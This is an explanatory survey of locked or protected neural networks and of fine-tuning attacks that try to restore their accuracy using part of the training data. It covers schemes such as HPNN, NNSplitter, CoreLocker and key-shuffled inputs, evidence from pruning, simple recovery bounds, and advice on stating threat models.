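# Fine-tuning attacks on protected models: testing how much performance an attacker can recover with part of the training data

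## What a protected model is and what a fine-tuning attack tries to do

A protected model, or locked model, is a neural network that its owner has altered so that it performs badly unless the user supplies a secret key. The key may be a set of original weight values, a transformation that undoes the alteration, or a string of bits held inside a chip. In a fine-tuning attack, the attacker tries to restore the model's performance without the key by training the altered network further on whatever data is available, often between 1% and 20% of what the owner used. If this works, the lock has failed, and the attacker has a useful model for a fraction of what the owner spent.

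### Weights, training and accuracy

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the label "cat", by passing numbers through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the results and a constant called a bias, and applies a simple function to the sum. The arrangement of the layers, called the architecture, is often public. The weights hold what the network has learned. A small image classifier has perhaps a hundred thousand weights, and a large language model has billions.

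Training sets the weights. As Goldstein, Patil and colleagues (2021), in *Preventing DNN Model IP Theft via Hardware Obfuscation*, describe the process, the weights start at random values, the network makes a prediction for an example with a known answer, and the size of the error determines how each weight changes. In the simplest version every weight $w$ moves by the rule

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

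where $L$ is the loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The examples make up the training set, and one complete pass through them is an epoch.

A pre-trained model has already been through this process. Fine-tuning continues it from the pre-trained weights with the same update rule, usually with less data and smaller steps. This worries the designers of locks because, if the altered weights are still a better starting point than random numbers, fine-tuning them on a small dataset will take the attacker further than training from scratch on the same data would.

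Accuracy is the share of held-out test examples that the model labels correctly. Chance accuracy is the accuracy of random guessing, which is $1/C$ for $C$ equally common classes. An accuracy of 12% is near-total failure on a ten-class task, where chance is 10%, but on a hundred-class task, where chance is 1%, it means the model has kept a good deal of its ability.

Tests of locks often use three collections of small labelled images. Fashion-MNIST contains greyscale pictures of clothing, 28 pixels square. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain colour photographs of animals, vehicles and other things, 32 pixels square, and CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10. Each collection includes 10,000 separate images for testing.

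| Dataset | Training images | Classes | Chance accuracy | 1% of the training set | 10% of the training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 60,000 | 10 | 10% | 600 (60 per class) | 6,000 (600 per class) |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 10 | 10% | 500 (50 per class) | 5,000 (500 per class) |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 100 | 1% | 500 (5 per class) | 5,000 (50 per class) |

The same percentage of the training data can give attackers quite different amounts of data per class. An attacker with 1% of CIFAR-100 has five images of each class, while one with 1% of Fashion-MNIST has sixty.

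### Why owners lock models

Training a good model takes labelled data, days or weeks of computing and skilled people, but anyone with access to the model's file can copy it, and that file often sits on hardware the owner does not control. Goldstein and colleagues consider phones, whose processors now include units for running neural networks. An attacker can intercept the model on its way to the phone or reverse-engineer the phone. The attacker can also watch the traffic between processor and memory, because many models are too large for the processor's cache and their weights have to travel back and forth.

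Dorfmeister, Ferrarotti and colleagues (2026), in *A PUF-Based Approach for Copy Protection of Intellectual Property*, begin with the cloning of factory machines. Reverse-engineering the hardware is laborious, but a counterfeiter who has done it can simply copy the software and the model. The counterfeiter can get the file from an update, a backup or a firmware download. The paper cites an estimate that product and brand piracy costs Germany 6.4 billion euros a year, but that figure covers all kinds of counterfeits and doesn't show how often people copy models.

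Licences offer limited protection. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan et al., 2024) notes that Meta's LLaMA language models leaked even though users had to sign terms of service to get them. An owner can instead keep the model on a central server and let customers send it queries, as many companies do, but then the owner pays for all the computing and the model cannot work offline.

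Locking is for owners who have to hand over the model file, and it is meant to make a stolen copy useless from the start. It is easy to confuse with watermarking, which helps an owner identify a stolen copy. The owner of a watermarked model builds some odd behaviour into it, such as a strange answer to one special image, and can later look for that behaviour in a suspected copy. *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) calls this "staining" and compares it to a copyright trap. *Authority Backdoor* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes watermarking as largely passive because it can establish ownership after a theft but cannot stop the thief from using the model.

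The phrase "robust to fine-tuning" has different meanings in research on watermarks and research on locks. A watermark is robust if it is still detectable after the thief trains the model further, while a lock is robust if further training does not restore the model's performance.

### Two meanings of encryption

Papers on locking often describe the model as "encrypted", and whether a fine-tuning attack is even possible depends on what they mean.

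In ordinary encryption, the owner runs the whole model file through a standard cipher such as AES (the Advanced Encryption Standard). To anyone without the key, the result looks like random bits and contains no network to train. An attacker could interpret those bits as weights, but this would be worse than starting from freshly initialized weights, because a random 32-bit pattern read as a floating-point number can have almost any size from about $10^{-38}$ to $10^{38}$, and roughly one pattern in 256 is infinite or not a number.

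A model encrypted as a whole file must still be decrypted to run, because the device needs the true weights to compute anything. Dorfmeister and colleagues note that an attacker who can observe a running program can wait until it has decrypted each part and then collect the whole. Decrypting the weights only when they are used exposes less but slows the model down.

Many owners therefore use partial encryption, sometimes called functional encryption (a term cryptographers use for something unrelated). They scramble some of the weights and leave the file in its normal format. The model still loads and runs, but it gives bad answers.

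The scheme that Dorfmeister and colleagues propose is a simple example. Its key comes from a physically unclonable function, or PUF: a circuit whose small manufacturing irregularities make it respond to a given input differently from every other copy of the same circuit. For each weight to be protected, written as a string of bits $w$, the owner sends the PUF a random input, receives a response $k$ and stores

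$$p = w \oplus k$$

The symbol $\oplus$ stands for "exclusive or", which flips the bits of $w$ where $k$ has a 1. Applying the same response again flips those bits back, so $p \oplus k = w$. On a cloned machine the PUF gives a different response, so the weight comes out wrong.

They tested this on four small classifiers, encrypting up to 40% of the weights in one layer of each and repeating the random choice of weights ten times. Accuracy fell significantly with 5% of the layer encrypted and approached chance at higher shares, which for a classifier of film reviews meant 10 to 20%. They concluded that encrypting around 20% of the weights degrades a model sufficiently.

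That is enough against a copier who runs the file as it stands, but the file still contains most of the trained weights. In the Fashion-MNIST classifier the protected layer has 100,352 weights, so encrypting 20% of them leaves about 80,000 unchanged, along with every weight outside the layer. Dorfmeister and colleagues did not test whether retraining could repair such a model. They conjectured that a mild lock, which lowers accuracy by only a few points, might have an advantage against fine-tuning, because the attacker would not easily see how the lock causes the drop. This seems doubtful, since training adjusts every weight that contributes to the error and the attacker does not need to know which ones the owner changed. Dorfmeister's institute, the Software Competence Center Hagenberg (SCCH), lists fine-tuning attacks on partially encrypted models as a major threat in its account of the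 same project, *Hardware-Dependent Encryption for AI Models* (2024).

Some schemes fall between the two senses. An owner can encrypt every weight separately and keep the file in its normal format, so the network still loads and runs, but with none of its original values. An attacker can fine-tune that network too, but can reuse little beyond the architecture.

### HPNN and the origin of the test

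Testing model protections by fine-tuning goes back to the Hardware Protected Neural Network (HPNN). Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava (2020), in *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models*, designed it so that owners could put a model on a public sharing platform and still control who used it. Anyone could download the weights, but only a device with the key embedded in its chip would run them properly.

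The idea comes from logic locking, a technique in which chip designers add key bits to a circuit so that it works only when all of them are correct. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks*, explain how HPNN carries this over to neural networks. The owner selects a small subset of the neurons and gives each of them a key bit $K$, either 0 or 1. A protected neuron with weights $a$, bias $b$ and input $x$ then computes

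$$z = (-1)^{K}(a \cdot x + b)$$

so a key bit of 1 reverses the sign of the sum. The network next applies a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose that the sum is 2.5 and the key bit is 1. On an authorised device the neuron computes −2.5 and outputs 0. Without the key it outputs 2.5. A sum of −2.5 goes wrong in the opposite direction, giving 0 where the later layers need 2.5. The owner trains the network with the key already in place, so all the weights adjust to these reversals, and removing them throws off one layer after another.

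The published HPNN file contains every weight as training left it, and the attacker is missing only one key bit for each protected neuron. Reversing the signs of the weights and bias in each neuron whose key bit is 1 would produce a fully working network without a lock, since $-(a \cdot x + b) = (-a) \cdot x + (-b)$. But the attacker does not know which neurons those are, and there are $2^n$ possible keys for $n$ protected neurons. Fine-tuning avoids guessing the key by gradually adjusting all the weights in search of any network that performs about as well as the unlocked one.

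Chakraborty and colleagues reported that unauthorised use cut accuracy by 73.22 to 80.17%, depending on the architecture and dataset. If those are percentage points, a ten-class model that began near 90% would fall close to chance. They also reported that HPNN was robust against fine-tuning by an attacker who holds a "thief" dataset, a small part of the original training data.

Part of this claim was about computation. According to Li and colleagues, the HPNN work found that fine-tuning from a random wrong key takes more computation than training a new model from scratch. This is a narrower claim than that fine-tuning cannot repair the model, and it matters most for an attacker with enough data to train a good model anyway. An attacker with a tenth of the data needs only a modest amount of computation either way, and will care much more about the final accuracy.

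Designers of later locks differ in how much protection they claim. Clifford and colleagues propose several "soft" locks, which make a model slower or less accurate on the wrong hardware, and estimate that breaking them takes about as many resources as fine-tuning the model. They also warn that a knowledgeable attacker with enough effort and access could get around any of their mechanisms used alone. *LLA* (2025) extends key-based locking to generative models, which produce text or images, and applies the lock after training, whereas HPNN has to build it in from the start. *LLA* sets a demanding standard, requiring that an adversary be unable to restore the model's performance by deciphering or bypassing the key.

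Fine-tuning is one of several ways to bypass the key. The attacker needs the locked weights and some data, but not a working copy of the model, and gets an approximation of the original. A key-recovery attacker tries to find the key itself, which gives access to the exact model. Li and colleagues do this to HPNN by sending chosen inputs to an authorised device and working out the key bits from its outputs, layer by layer. This requires the device but no training data. In a third attack, called model extraction or distillation, the attacker collects the working model's outputs for many inputs and trains another network to imitate them. *Preventing Distillation-based Attacks on Neural Network IP* (2022) notes that this attacker does not have to break the key, although knowing the architecture makes the training much easier. A lock can withstand one of these attacks and fail against another.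 Li and colleagues concluded from their key recovery that HPNN-style locking is insecure, but their result does not show how well HPNN resists an attacker who has only the published weights and a thief dataset.

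## How models are locked and what the locked weights still reveal

HPNN hides only its key bits. Later locks instead hide a few hundred weight values, the order of the weights, the way to prepare an input image, or entire layers. The attacker has to replace whatever the owner hides, but can use everything else in the file as a starting point for fine-tuning.

### Changing or removing influential weights

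The lightest locks change a handful of numbers. Xue, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *AdvParams*, find them with the same derivatives that training uses, except that the aim is to raise the loss. The owner runs 300 labelled images through the trained model, computes $\partial L/\partial w$ for every weight in a layer and picks the weight whose derivative is largest in absolute value. That weight then moves by

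$$\Delta w = \theta \cdot \operatorname{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\right)\cdot (w_{\max} - w_{\min})$$

where $w_{\max}$ and $w_{\min}$ are the layer's largest and smallest weights. Xue and colleagues set $\theta$ to 0.07, so a step covers 7% of the layer's range. A clipping rule keeps the new value inside that range so that it doesn't stand out. The owner repeats the step, going from layer to layer, until the loss passes a threshold.

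Changing 23 of 329,677 weights lowered a Fashion-MNIST classifier's accuracy from 91.01% to 10.36%, and changing 47 of 850,864 lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's from 92.02% to 10.86%. Changes to layer 22 alone lowered the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 9.63%. The key lists the position of each changed weight and the amount added, which an authorised user subtracts. All the other weights keep their trained values.

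In *NNSplitter*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2023) lock a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, by changing 275 of its 11.17 million weights. They store the key that undoes these changes in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated hardware area whose contents the device's user cannot read. A TEE may have only about 10 megabytes available, so they keep the key small by changing only weights whose original values are close to a constant $c$. For the CIFAR-10 model, $c$ is −0.0012 and the original values must be within 0.00008 of it. The TEE can then replace all 275 changed weights with $c$ without hurting accuracy, so the key needs to contain only 275 positions and one number. A search program, trained by trial and error, picks the filters (small grids of weights that slide across the image) where changes do the most harm.

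This saving weakens the secret because the hidden values are all close to zero, so hiding them adds little protection beyond hiding their positions. An attacker who found the 275 positions could probably set those weights to zero and have nearly the original model.

*CoreLocker* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) deletes weights instead of altering them. The owner ranks the filters by the sum of their absolute weights, or by the scaling factors that the network applies to each filter's output, then sets the top 5% to zero along with their connections into the next layer. The deleted weights are the key, and the owner needs no training data to choose them. Unlike an attacker on NNSplitter, an attacker on CoreLocker has to relearn missing values through fine-tuning or manage without them, although most of the network is still there.

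Both groups compared their choice of weights with a random choice of the same size:

| Lock | Model and dataset | Weights changed or removed | Original accuracy | Locked accuracy | Accuracy with random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 275 of 11.17 million | 93.07% | 10.00% | 91.35% |
| NNSplitter | MobileNet-v2, CIFAR-10 | 835 of 2.24 million | 93.91% | 10.48% | 78.18% |
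| NNSplitter | MobileNet-v2, CIFAR-100 | 447 of 2.25 million | 74.29% | 1.00% | 50.92% |
| CoreLocker | ResNet-164, CIFAR-10 | 5% | 94.71% | 10.01% | 85.23% |
| CoreLocker | DenseNet-40, CIFAR-100 | 5% | 74.53% | 1.04% | 57.52% |

The damage therefore depends mostly on which parts of the network the owner removes, rather than how much. This allows a small key but helps security less, because a network that still scores 85% after losing a random 5% of its parts has plenty of spare capacity that an attacker can use to repair it.

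### Scrambling whole layers

Pan, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Device-Bind Key-Storageless Hardware AI Model IP Protection*, take their key from a PUF, as Dorfmeister and colleagues do, but use it to scramble every weight in a layer. They first write the layer's weights out as one long list. Part of the key sets the starting point of the formula

$$s_{i+1} = \lambda s_i (1 - s_i)$$

which produces erratic numbers for suitable values of $\lambda$, but always the same numbers from the same start. The owner generates one number per weight, sorts the numbers and moves the weights in the way that the sorting moved the numbers. The rest of the key drives another erratic formula, which gives each weight a number between 0 and 1. The owner adds that number to the weight if it is below 0.5 and subtracts it otherwise. The device reverses all this one layer at a time, just before it uses the layer.

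Reordering alone would leave every original value in the file, but in the wrong place. The additions and subtractions obscure more, because trained weights are often no larger than a few hundredths and the shifts can be as large as 1. An attacker can still read any layer the owner leaves unscrambled, but if the owner scrambles every layer, the attacker has little more than the architecture.

### Training on transformed images or feature maps

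An owner can also lock a model by transforming its input images instead of its weights. In *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model with Secret Key*, MaungMaung and Kiya (2021) cut each image into small square blocks and apply the same secret operation to every block. The simplest version shuffles the pixel values within a block. Another inverts some of the values, turning $x$ into $255 - x$, and a third encrypts some of them. The key determines where each value moves, or which values are inverted or encrypted. They train the model on the transformed images, and an authorised user has to transform each new image in the same way.

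The file contains a complete classifier for scrambled images, so an attacker only needs to reproduce the scrambling. The number of possible keys is large. A 2 × 2 block of a colour image holds 12 values, which can be arranged in 12! (about 479 million) orders. A 4 × 4 block holds 48, and 48! is about $10^{61}$. But shuffling is a linear operation, so an attacker could train a small new layer in front of the model to do it. This layer needs 144 weights for 2 × 2 blocks and 2,304 for 4 × 4 blocks.

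The same two researchers later moved the shuffle inside the network, in *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model Using Feature Maps* (AprilPyone and Kiya, 2021). They shuffled feature maps, the grids of numbers that filters pass to the next layer. A block now covers many filters, so the number of possible keys rises to between 256! and 2048!, depending on the layer. A wrong key cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 95% to about 10%, whereas the model trained on images with shuffled 2 × 2 blocks still reached 36.55% with a wrong key.

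They also tried to guess the key by swapping two positions at a time and keeping each swap that raised accuracy. This brought the model with 2048! possible keys to 89.30% accuracy. A partly correct order presumably restores some accuracy, so the search can improve the key step by step without trying every possibility, and the size of the key space is a poor measure of the lock's strength.

*ModelLock* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses a text prompt as part of the key. The owner has an image-generating model redraw 95% of the training images according to an instruction such as "with oil pastel", and keeps their correct labels. The owner leaves the other 5% unchanged but gives them a wrong label, then fine-tunes a public pre-trained model on the mixture. The locked model works on pictures redrawn in oil pastel and fails on ordinary ones. Across six datasets, average accuracy on ordinary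 images fell from 93.94% to 5.72%. An authorised user needs the prompt, the same image generator and the same editing settings.

Here too, the file contains all the weights. A cat in an oil-pastel image has ears and whiskers in the same places as a cat in a photograph, so much of what the model has learned should carry over to photographs once the attacker has trained away the rule that links ordinary images to the wrong label.

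Sutton and colleagues lock vision models without retraining them, and a small patch in the input image unlocks them. Deleting the part of the network that disrupts its output leaves the model permanently locked. They also argue mathematically that the lock survives fine-tuning that changes the network only slightly, but an attacker who wants to repair the model has no reason to keep the changes small.

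### Withholding layers in a trusted execution environment

A whole model rarely fits inside a TEE, although running it there would be the simplest option. On small devices the secure memory is tens of kilobytes, according to *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026), and even compact models need far more. The processors that run networks quickly are also usually outside the TEE. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on phone models and defences against them, describes the usual compromise of running the sensitive parts inside the TEE and the rest outside.

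Some owners keep whole layers inside a protected environment, whether early, middle or late ones. *Amulet* (2025) notes that this leaves the other layers directly exposed. An attacker can replace the missing layers with randomly initialized ones and train them together with the exposed layers. If the late layers are missing, the exposed part still turns an image into useful features, and the attacker only has to learn how to turn those features into predictions.

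Other schemes keep all the layers outside the TEE but alter their weights first. ShadowNet changes the order of the filters and multiplies each by a random number before sending them to the fast processor, then corrects the results inside the TEE. Multiplying a filter by one number leaves the ratios between its weights unchanged, so ShadowNet hides the weights only partly, and attackers have matched altered weights to those of public models. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) lists several variants of this approach. One called Magnitude moves the largest weights into the TEE, much as CoreLocker removes the largest filters, and another called LoRO covers the weights with a mask built from two small matrices.

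### Why accuracy can fall to chance while the features survive

In all these locks except full scrambling, most of the trained weights are still present, yet the model does no better than guessing. This happens because accuracy only measures whether the final answer is right.

NNSplitter's locked ResNet-18 scored 10.00% on CIFAR-10. A model that predicts the same class for every image would score the same, because the test set has 1,000 images of each of the ten classes. Such a model can still distinguish the classes internally. Suppose a model picks the class with the highest score, and its scores for a photograph of a dog are 8 for "dog", 5 for "cat" and less for the rest. If the owner adds 50 to the "cat" score for every image, the model always predicts "cat", but subtracting 50 would fully restore its accuracy.

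AprilPyone and Kiya locked the last group of layers in one model. When they ran it with no shuffle, it was right 1.30% of the time, much worse than chance. A score this far below chance is only possible if the outputs still depend strongly on the true class.

The clearest example comes from Pan and colleagues, who scrambled only the last layer of a small handwritten-digit classifier. That layer has 1,290 of the model's 241,546 parameters. Accuracy dropped to 10.12%, but the four earlier layers still computed exactly what they had before. An attacker therefore needs only a new last layer, and fine-tuning with 1% of the training data brought accuracy back to 81.19%.

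Damage to an early layer works differently because it distorts the input to every later layer. Wang and colleagues tested this on 80 fully connected networks of different sizes, trained on handwritten digits to an average accuracy of 98.6%. When they removed the largest 0.002% of the weights from each network, most networks with more than six hidden layers and more than 3,000 neurons per layer lost over 50% of their accuracy. Accuracy fell to about 10% in most of the largest networks. Adding a layer had about the same effect as adding 1,000 neurons to every layer.

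Wang and colleagues also derive an upper limit on how much a network's output can vary between inputs. The limit shrinks when the owner removes large weights, and a network whose weights are all zero gives the same output for every input. They present further bounds as a guarantee that the locked output differs from the original. However, the key step puts an upper limit on the probability of a large difference, where a guarantee would need a lower limit. The theory also covers only the output before anyone retrains the model, so it doesn't show how hard the repair is.

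### How gradient descent repairs the damage

The example with the inflated "cat" score also shows why a repair may need little data. Classifiers usually turn their scores into probabilities, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class. The derivative of this loss with respect to the score $z_c$ of class $c$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_c} = p_c - y_c$$

where $p_c$ is the probability that the model gives to class $c$, and $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. After the owner adds 50, the model gives "cat" a probability of almost 1 for every image. For each image that isn't a cat, the derivative for the "cat" score is therefore about 1, which tells gradient descent to lower it. The derivative for the correct class is about −1, so that score should rise.

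If the attacker has one image of each class, trains only the ten constants added to the scores and uses a learning rate of 0.1, the average derivative for "cat" is 0.9. Its constant therefore falls by 0.09 per step, while each of the other nine rises by 0.01. The gap of 50 closes by 0.1 per step and disappears after about 500 steps. Ten images are enough to undo this lock, and a full training set would give almost the same derivatives because every image moves the constants in the same direction at this stage.

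Real damage is more complicated, but the error at the output still passes back through the layers and produces a derivative for each weight that contributed to it. Training can then adjust later layers to compensate for a faulty filter or stop using its output.

Gradient descent cannot repair some kinds of damage. If the owner sets to zero both the incoming and outgoing weights of a neuron that has no bias, the derivatives for those weights are all zero, so the weights stay at zero however long the attacker trains. CoreLocker removes filters in roughly this way. The attacker can get around this by giving the zeroed filters small random values before training.

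An owner may also shape the weights to make further training harder. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) does this to a model that works normally for everyone. Fine-tuning the locked version at the highest learning rate tested made it diverge, while the ordinary version trained stably. The ordinary version needed 4.8 times fewer tokens (pieces of text) to match the locked version's best result. This lock is meant to stop people adapting a model that already works, which is a different purpose, but it shows that easy repair is not inevitable.

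### Evidence from pruned networks

To make a neural network smaller and faster, researchers prune it by removing weights, often so many that it stops working, and then retrain the rest. *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (2015) already recommended keeping the surviving weights when retraining instead of reinitializing the pruned layers, because the features in different layers have adapted to one another.

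In *PERP*, Zimmer, Andoni and colleagues (2023) noticed that pruning can reduce a model to nearly random performance, yet retraining restores the performance in far fewer steps than training from scratch would need to reduce the loss by the same amount. They concluded that the pruned network probably still has most of its useful features, in distorted form. To test how much of the network has to be retrained, they pruned OPT-2.7B, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, and retrained only selected parts for 1,000 steps. Retraining only the biases (0.03% of the parameters) recovered most of the lost performance, as did retraining only the scale and shift parameters of the normalisation layers (0.01%). Retraining only the final layer hardly helped, presumably because the pruning had damaged every layer before it.

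This is strong evidence that features survive, but Zimmer and colleagues saved computation and memory while retraining on a huge collection of text, and a fine-tuning attacker is usually short of data. *Studying the Plasticity in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks using Random Pruning* (2018) is closer to the attacker's position. With a tenth of the training data, image networks reached their best accuracy after two epochs under almost every pruning method, including random removal, though more data raised that accuracy. In one test, retraining only the fully connected layers at the end gave 66.23%, compared with 67% for retraining everything.

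In *STARFISH*, Maon, Melamed and Shamir (2026) removed 75% of the weights of DeiT-B, an image classifier, and recovered 82% of its original accuracy using 0.4% as many images as the training set contains. They trained the damaged network to reproduce the internal states of the intact one, which an attacker doesn't have, so their comparison with ordinary training on correct answers is more relevant. After they removed 80% of the weights, ordinary training reached 56.84% accuracy and their own method 73.26%, compared with 81.73% for the intact model.

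Pruning is an imperfect parallel to locking. It removes far more weights, often half or more, whereas CoreLocker removes 5% and NNSplitter changes a few thousandths of a percent. But pruning usually removes the least important weights, while a lock removes or changes the most important ones, so the two differences bias the comparison in opposite directions.

### How many examples a repair needs in a linear model

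In a simple model, we can count how much data an attacker needs. The original model multiplies each of the 10,000 numbers in an input $x$ by its own weight in $w$ and adds the results, so that $y = w \cdot x$. The owner changes 10 of the weights and publishes the altered list $v$. The attacker has some random inputs with their exact correct outputs.

For each example the attacker can subtract the locked model's output from the correct one:

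$$r = y - v \cdot x = (w - v)\cdot x = d \cdot x$$

The attacker now only has to find the correction $d$, which has 10,000 entries, only 10 of which are nonzero. The number of examples needed depends on what the attacker knows.

If the attacker knows which 10 weights the owner changed, they have 10 unknown numbers to solve for. Each example gives one equation, so 10 examples are enough.

If the attacker doesn't know the positions, there are about $2.7 \times 10^{33}$ possible sets of 10. In principle 20 examples would settle which is right, but nobody could check them all. A practical method is to look for the correction that fits the examples and has the smallest total of absolute values, which favours corrections with many zeros. The number of examples it needs is on the order of

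$$10 \times \ln\!\left(\frac{10{,}000}{10}\right) = 10 \times \ln(1{,}000) \approx 69$$

times a small constant. *Convex recovery of a structured signal from independent random linear measurements* (2014) puts the constant at about 2, which gives 138, and a slightly different formula quoted in *Simple Bounds for Recovering Low-complexity Models* (2011) gives 151. The change from failure to success is abrupt. *Living on the edge* (2013) proves that in problems of this kind recovery almost always fails below a certain number of examples and almost always works a little above it.

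An attacker who learns all 10,000 weights from scratch needs 10,000 examples. Starting from the locked weights reduces the data needed by a factor of about 70, even though the attacker doesn't know which weights are wrong.

Changing more weights doesn't necessarily help the owner. Take a layer whose weights form a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, and suppose that the owner adds to it the product $BA$ of a 1,000 × 4 matrix $B$ and a 4 × 1,000 matrix $A$. Such a change has rank 4, and it can alter all 1,000,000 weights. But $B$ and $A$ together contain only 8,000 numbers, and 16 of those are redundant, because for any invertible 4 × 4 matrix $G$ the pair $BG$ and $G^{-1}A$ has the same product. The change has

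$$4 \times (1{,}000 + 1{,}000 - 4) = 7{,}984$$

free numbers, less than 1% of a million. *Simple Bounds for Recovering Low-complexity Models* shows that 23,920 random measurements of the matrix are enough to recover a change like this. LoRO's mask comes from low-rank matrices too. Attackers also have a ready-made tool for such corrections in LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that freezes the existing weights and trains only two thin matrices whose product it adds to them.

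These counts are not forecasts for real attacks, mainly because ordinary gradient descent doesn't search for corrections with many zeros. In the linear example, each update is a combination of the attacker's inputs, so training moves the weights only in the directions those inputs span. With random inputs in 10,000 dimensions, training on 69 inputs removes on average 0.69% of the squared error on new examples, and training on 1,000 removes 10%. To get the reductions above, an attacker has to search deliberately for a sparse or low-rank correction.

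Repair is also harder in a deep network than in the example because the network is not linear, so the effect of changing one weight depends on the input and on the other weights, and because a label such as "cat" carries much less information than an exact output. But photographs are far from random, so the useful corrections may lie in relatively few directions. Many different settings of the weights can also give the same accuracy, and the attacker only has to find one of them.

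## Stating the claim and the attacker before the test

The attacker in the linear example needed 10, about 140 or 10,000 examples, depending on what they knew. A claim that a lock is "robust to fine-tuning" therefore means little until it specifies the attacker and defines success. Zhou and colleagues required, when designing NNSplitter, that attackers be unable to improve the locked model's accuracy "significantly" with "reasonable efforts". No experiment could show that a lock fails this requirement, because they gave no number for either term.

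*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* defines success in a way that an experiment can check. The attacker gets a fixed number of labelled examples and wins by producing a model $\hat{M}$ that comes close enough to the original model $M$:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(\hat{M}) \ge \mathrm{Acc}(M) - \delta$$

The choice of $\delta$ can decide whether a lock passes the test. In a test in *LymphNode* (2026), an attacker with 10% of CIFAR-10 raised a locked model's accuracy to 52.46%, compared with about 95% before locking. The lock passes if $\delta$ is 5 percentage points and fails if it is 45. Owners should therefore set the target accuracy before the test, perhaps at the lowest level at which they would lose customers to a pirated copy.

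The claim also needs a threat model, which describes what the attacker has, knows and can do. For example, an attacker might have the locked CIFAR-10 classifier, 500 labelled images from its training set (50 per class), any public model and 100 hours on one graphics processor (GPU), and know everything about the lock except the key. The complete claim would then be that this attacker cannot produce a model that scores above 80% on the standard test set. A single successful attack within those limits would refute the claim.

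### Describing the attacker's data

Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers by querying them. Only a small fraction stated a threat model explicitly, and some of those ran experiments that didn't match it. The review sorts attackers' data into four kinds, which apply equally well to fine-tuning attacks. Suppose the target is a hospital's X-ray classifier:

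- Original data come from the same distribution as the training set, such as X-rays from the same hospital.
- Problem-domain data have the same subject but a different source, such as a public collection of X-rays from elsewhere.
- Non-problem-domain data are unrelated, such as holiday photographs.
- A data-free attacker has no real images and has to generate some.

The term "original data" is ambiguous when the owner trains on half of a collection and the attacker holds the other half. Some researchers call the attacker's half original, as Oliynyk and colleagues do, and others call it problem-domain. A report of a recovery test should therefore state whether the attacker holds the owner's training images or other images from the same collection. The unlocked model usually labels its own training images almost perfectly, so fine-tuning on them pulls the weights towards settings that reproduce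 its behaviour. It makes mistakes on fresh images, and fine-tuning on those pulls the weights away from its behaviour wherever it was wrong. Fresh images may also teach the model something new, so it isn't obvious which kind helps the attacker more.

Most tests draw the attacker's data from the training set, which is convenient, but a real attacker may find that data harder to get. *MirageNet* (2026) suggests that attackers could obtain part of it through membership inference, a way of judging whether a model was trained on a particular example. However, membership inference only helps attackers sort examples they already have.

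The claim should also include the source of the attacker's labels. In *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023), the attacker gets them by querying a working copy of the model on a device. Zhang and colleagues checked 24 popular Android apps and found that all of them returned only the predicted label, without the model's confidence. The predicted label is enough to label an unlabelled image, so an attacker who owns an authorised phone can label as many images as the query limit allows. A test that counts only the images labelled at the start would underestimate this attacker.

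Class balance matters most when the dataset is small. Zhou and colleagues gave their attacker a random sample of the training set and drew a new one for each of five trials. In a random 1% of CIFAR-100, a given class has about a 0.6% chance of having no images, so nearly half of such samples miss at least one of the 100 classes. An attacker who chooses which images to collect would avoid this, so a test with random samples may make the protection look slightly stronger than it is.

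### Why a percentage is not enough

If an owner doubles the training set, an attacker with 5,000 images drops from 10% of the data to 5%, but still has the same images. The percentage depends partly on the size of the owner's training set, which has no direct effect on the attack.

Even 1% of a large training set can be plenty of data. For a trillion-token text collection, it is 10 billion tokens. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues at Apple) used about 2.9 billion tokens to train replacements for all the feed-forward layers of a small language model. The training could compare each replacement with the original layer, which an attacker cannot do, but the result still suggests that 10 billion tokens is a lot of data for a repair.

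It can also be unclear what the percentage refers to. Many owners start from a public model and fine-tune it on private data. If the private set has 5,000 documents, 1% of it is 50 documents, while 1% of all the model's training data might be billions of words. Oliynyk and colleagues recommend relating the attacker's count to the size of the model or its training set, because a raw count does not reflect how hard the task is. A claim should therefore give the count, the count per class and the percentage, and name the set the percentage refers to.

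### The argument for a small dataset

Zhou and colleagues gave their attacker between 1% and 10% of the training data. They argued that an attacker with ample data could train a competitive model and would have little incentive to steal one. *D-ADD* (2025), which describes a defence against copying through queries, makes the same argument. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) extends it to resources in general, arguing that someone with far more resources could train a separate model, so protecting the released one would matter less.

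This is reasonable for a small image classifier, which anyone with the data can train in a few hours. It is much weaker where computing is the main expense. Zhou and colleagues themselves give massive computing costs as one reason models are valuable, and an attacker who has all the data but cannot afford to train a model still has a motive to steal one. Language models are the clearest case, because so much of their training text is public. Sakamoto and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker's computing budget is far below the cost of training a comparable model or distilling one from the locked model's outputs, since no lock can stop an attacker who can afford either.

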